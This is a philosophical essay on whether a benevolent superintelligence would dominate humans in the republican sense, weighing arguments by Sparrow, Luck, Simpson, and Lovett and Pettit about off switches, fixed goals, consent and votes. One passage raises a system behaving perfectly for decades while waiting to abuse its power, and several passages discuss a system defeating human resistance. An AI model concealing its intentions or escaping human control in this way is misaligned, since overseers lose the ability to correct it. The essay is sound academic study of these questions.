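Sparrow says that concern for human freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He calls worrying about friendly AI a distraction, and argues that if there is a real risk of superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. His conclusion is conditional because he says he struggles to form an opinion on how likely superintelligence is.

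Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains with an analogy why so much depends on the best outcome. People board planes despite a small risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. In the same way, if life as a pet is the best that superintelligence can offer, and that life is bad, nobody needs to calculate the chance of something worse. (This assumes that not building it wouldn't be worse still.)

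But "distraction" is too strong. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that a kind master's subject may be better off than a cruel master's, although both are dominated. If somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, few things about it will matter more than whether it is kind.

Sparrow also counts only the freedom that people would lose to the machine. A system that restrained violent husbands and corrupt policemen would protect many people from the masters they have now. Republicans distinguish domination by private people from domination by the state, and their standard reply is that ending the first doesn't entitle a ruler to practise the second. This reply shows that the machine would still be a master, but not that a battered wife would have been freer without it. To justify halting research on grounds of freedom alone, Sparrow would need to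 compare the freedom people would lose to the machine with the freedom they would lose to their present masters without it.

He does allow that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat and not a promise. They might have to agree if the AI would cure most diseases, for example, or prevent a war that would kill everyone. So the argument is a reason not to build a superintelligence, but its strength depends on what people would give up by not building one.

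### Luck's comparison with God

Luck restates the argument to begin with its value judgement, that we should want to be free. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us, and therefore should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. He then replaces the superintelligence with God in the same argument.

Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and whose perfect goodness follows from these properties. This God need only be able to intervene in the world, and may never have done so. Sparrow's reasons seem to apply just as well here. God's goodness doesn't limit what God could do, nobody could overthrow God, and no one could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God. Luck thinks that people who would like God to exist, including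 atheists who would like to be wrong, have to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Luck rejects the first claim, that we should want to be free, at least if that means being as free as possible. He asks readers to compare two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives people wonderful technology, they become decadent, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future the system can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other it can, and it stops them. Luck prefers the second future, even though the system dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be under a dominator that would interfere only when that was right.

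Luck uses the example of parenting to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children.

He concedes most of what Sparrow set out to prove, agreeing that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free. He isn't confident that a real one would be the right kind of agent, and he says developing it could be very bad for other reasons. The two disagree about whether the loss of freedom would by itself make the outcome bad.

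The comparison with God is a challenge for believers, but a determined republican can accept its conclusion and say that a universe with an absolute ruler is worse in that respect, whoever the ruler is. Many believers can reply that God has a right to rule them because God made them, whereas people would have made the machine. In Luck's version, God is also good by definition, while the machine's makers would only hope that it was good.

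Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. The second case does seem worse, because people would have to judge from the system's conduct whether it interfered only for the right reasons. A system waiting for a better moment to abuse its power could also behave perfectly for forty years.

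Luck's story about the aliens shows that people shouldn't have unlimited power over others, but it supports an unlimited guardian only if no accountable one is available. Republicans would also want something to stop the attack, because the aliens are at the mercy of humans who answer to nobody. A galactic court in which both humans and aliens had a say could stop it without dominating either. Such a court may not be available in Luck's imagined galaxy, but applying the example anywhere else requires an argument that no accountable guardian is available there.

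### Fixed goals, a switch, consent and a vote

Changing the story in small ways shows what Pettit's account requires.

Suppose the system can't change its own goals. Pettit normally dismisses limits that come from the powerful agent's own character, but *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) reports an exception for limits that disable the agent, as a phobia does. A man terrified of heights can't climb to his neighbour's window, but a man who has only promised himself not to still can. Fixed goals are usually more like the promise. A system whose permanent goal is to look after people still has to decide what that involves, and it could close the woman's newspaper if it concluded that writing was making her ill. She would have no way to challenge the decision, so the system still dominates her.

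The domination would end if the system were designed to be incapable of acting against people's interests as they understood them. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve freedom but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also suspects that a machine with limits on what it can want wouldn't be a genuine agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Luck is right, but this doesn't resolve the doubt about whether anyone could impose the limit. Permanent goals would also make any mistake in them permanent, and if engineers could still edit the goals, people would be subject to the engineers.

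Now suppose people have a working off switch that the system can't disable, but they would starve if they used it. The switch protects them only against treatment worse than starvation, much as a driver's threat to quit protects her only against losses larger than those she would suffer by quitting. The system can still treat them in any way that is less bad than starvation.

A benevolent system might give way sooner, because it would hate to see people starve. People could then get concessions by threatening to use the switch, as a hunger striker can from a soft-hearted jailer. But the threat would work only because the system cared about them, so on Pettit's account they would still depend on its goodwill. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues more generally that a formal override is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Central banks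 are independent partly because legislators can change their mandates, and occasionally do. A switch would remove most of the domination if people kept enough food, seed and working farms to live decently without the system, because they could use the switch over much smaller wrongs.

Consent to the arrangement would remove the domination if people could withdraw it and had a tolerable life to go back to, but not if it were irreversible. In Pettit's example, a drinker has a friend lock up his alcohol and gives her the key on condition that she returns it at 24 hours' notice, so he waits on his own terms. If she made him wait just as long because she found him irritating, or because she had decided what was good for him, she would dominate him. Suppose everyone had agreed to the arrangement forty years ago in a referendum that nobody can reverse. That would be like giving away the key for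 good. The voters might not be able to complain of being tricked, but they would have no control now, and anyone under forty never voted.

The last change, letting people vote to alter the system's instructions, is the most promising. On Pettit's account, a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, and elections are part of that control. But their influence must not depend on the ruler's permission. Suppose 60 percent vote to reopen schools run by humans, and the system predicts that this will harm the children. It might obey only because it respects elections, in which case the voters still have their schools by its permission. If it obeys because it can't do otherwise, the voters control it. If the system also supplies the voters' news, it must be unable to steer the vote too.

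For human governments, Pettit adds a second protection, the people's readiness to resist rulers who ignore the result. This protection fails against a superintelligence that could defeat any resistance. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in capability itself. According to the paper, Pettit's theory was not designed for a ruler that radically outperforms everyone who might contest its decisions, and will need new work to cover one.

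Institutions may be able to constrain even a superintelligence. Votes could bind a very capable system if people outside it kept control of the electricity and the food supply, or if they could replace its parts one at a time. But the system would then no longer have the power the thought experiment gives it. Each of these changes removes the domination only if it gives people something the system can't take back or removes the system's power to interfere.

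### Neighbours could overpower you too

Simpson takes the complaint about "cheap domination" further than most critics. He argues that, on Pettit's theory, everyone's neighbours already dominate them, so people would be unfree even without a superintelligence.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him together, though none could alone. When one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson thinks the slave still depends on his masters' goodwill when all three are benevolent, since the only difference is that two of them, rather than one, would have to change their minds before he could be controlled. In either case, he would be wise to stay in their favor.

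Simpson's realistic example is a young Dalit man, from the group that Hindu caste rules treated as untouchable, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. Villagers once lynched people for this. Suppose everyone in the village now rejects the caste system, and the man no longer thinks about it. The villagers could still attack him together, and only their convictions prevent it. So if a slave remains unfree even when his master has a change of heart, this man remains unfree too.

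State protection doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to control the state. Pettit gives that job to the people, who must be able to resist the state together. But a people that can bring down a government can also crush any one of its own members. Simpson concludes that nobody, not even a king, can have republican freedom. He thinks freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's self-restraint, and that the older republicans were right to treat civic virtue as essential to it. If he is right, a superintelligence of reliably good character might leave people free, and Sparrow's second premise fails.

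Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might join forces don't yet have the power to act together. They describe a woman who jogs through a park past the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her. Even if two of them want to attack her, they can't do it together until each knows what the other wants and they share a plan, such as a place to meet. Finding an accomplice is risky, because most of the neighbours would be horrified to be asked, so she has no reason to fear or flatter them as she runs past.

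The conditions are different in another of their examples, a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. A Black customer walks in, and all the white customers know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will help. Lovett and Pettit hold that these customers dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee, because only their own wishes stop them from throwing him out. Their account also explains how a people could resist a government without dominating each citizen. In a healthy democracy, people know that others will join them in resisting a coup but not in attacking a random neighbour.

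This is a good answer to the claim that everybody dominates everybody, but it concedes something to Simpson. A would-be attacker in the park can't find an accomplice largely because the other neighbours are decent people. Their decency is an outside check on him, as the theory requires, but the jogger's freedom still depends on it. Lovett and Pettit also admit that the slave with three kind masters may have good reason to fear them, since they could easily form a plan, but they say he faces a high probability of domination and not domination itself. That distinction offers him little comfort when the masters need only one conversation to form the plan. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

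In his 2026 paper, Pettit asks only for adequate protection. People don't need to be safe from trivial penalties. The law also needn't guard against every threat, because social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful. A rich man may leave his neighbours alone because he would hate to be shunned.

None of this helps much with the superintelligence. It could act on a single decision, without finding an accomplice or agreeing on a meeting place. Shunning it would work only if it cared what people thought of it, and that again depends on its own will. If it consisted of a million copies with the same goals and a shared plan, they would meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions more easily than the customers in the café. The republican answer to Simpson therefore protects Sparrow's argument by explaining why a crowd of neighbours usually isn't a master and one overwhelmingly powerful agent is.

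Some critics don't accept that such an agent makes anyone less free. Simpson describes the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without reducing their freedom. Many people would feel free living near such a giant, but his neighbours grow their own food and can go for years without thinking of him. People under the superintelligence eat what it grows, so it could ruin them without attacking anyone, just by stopping work.
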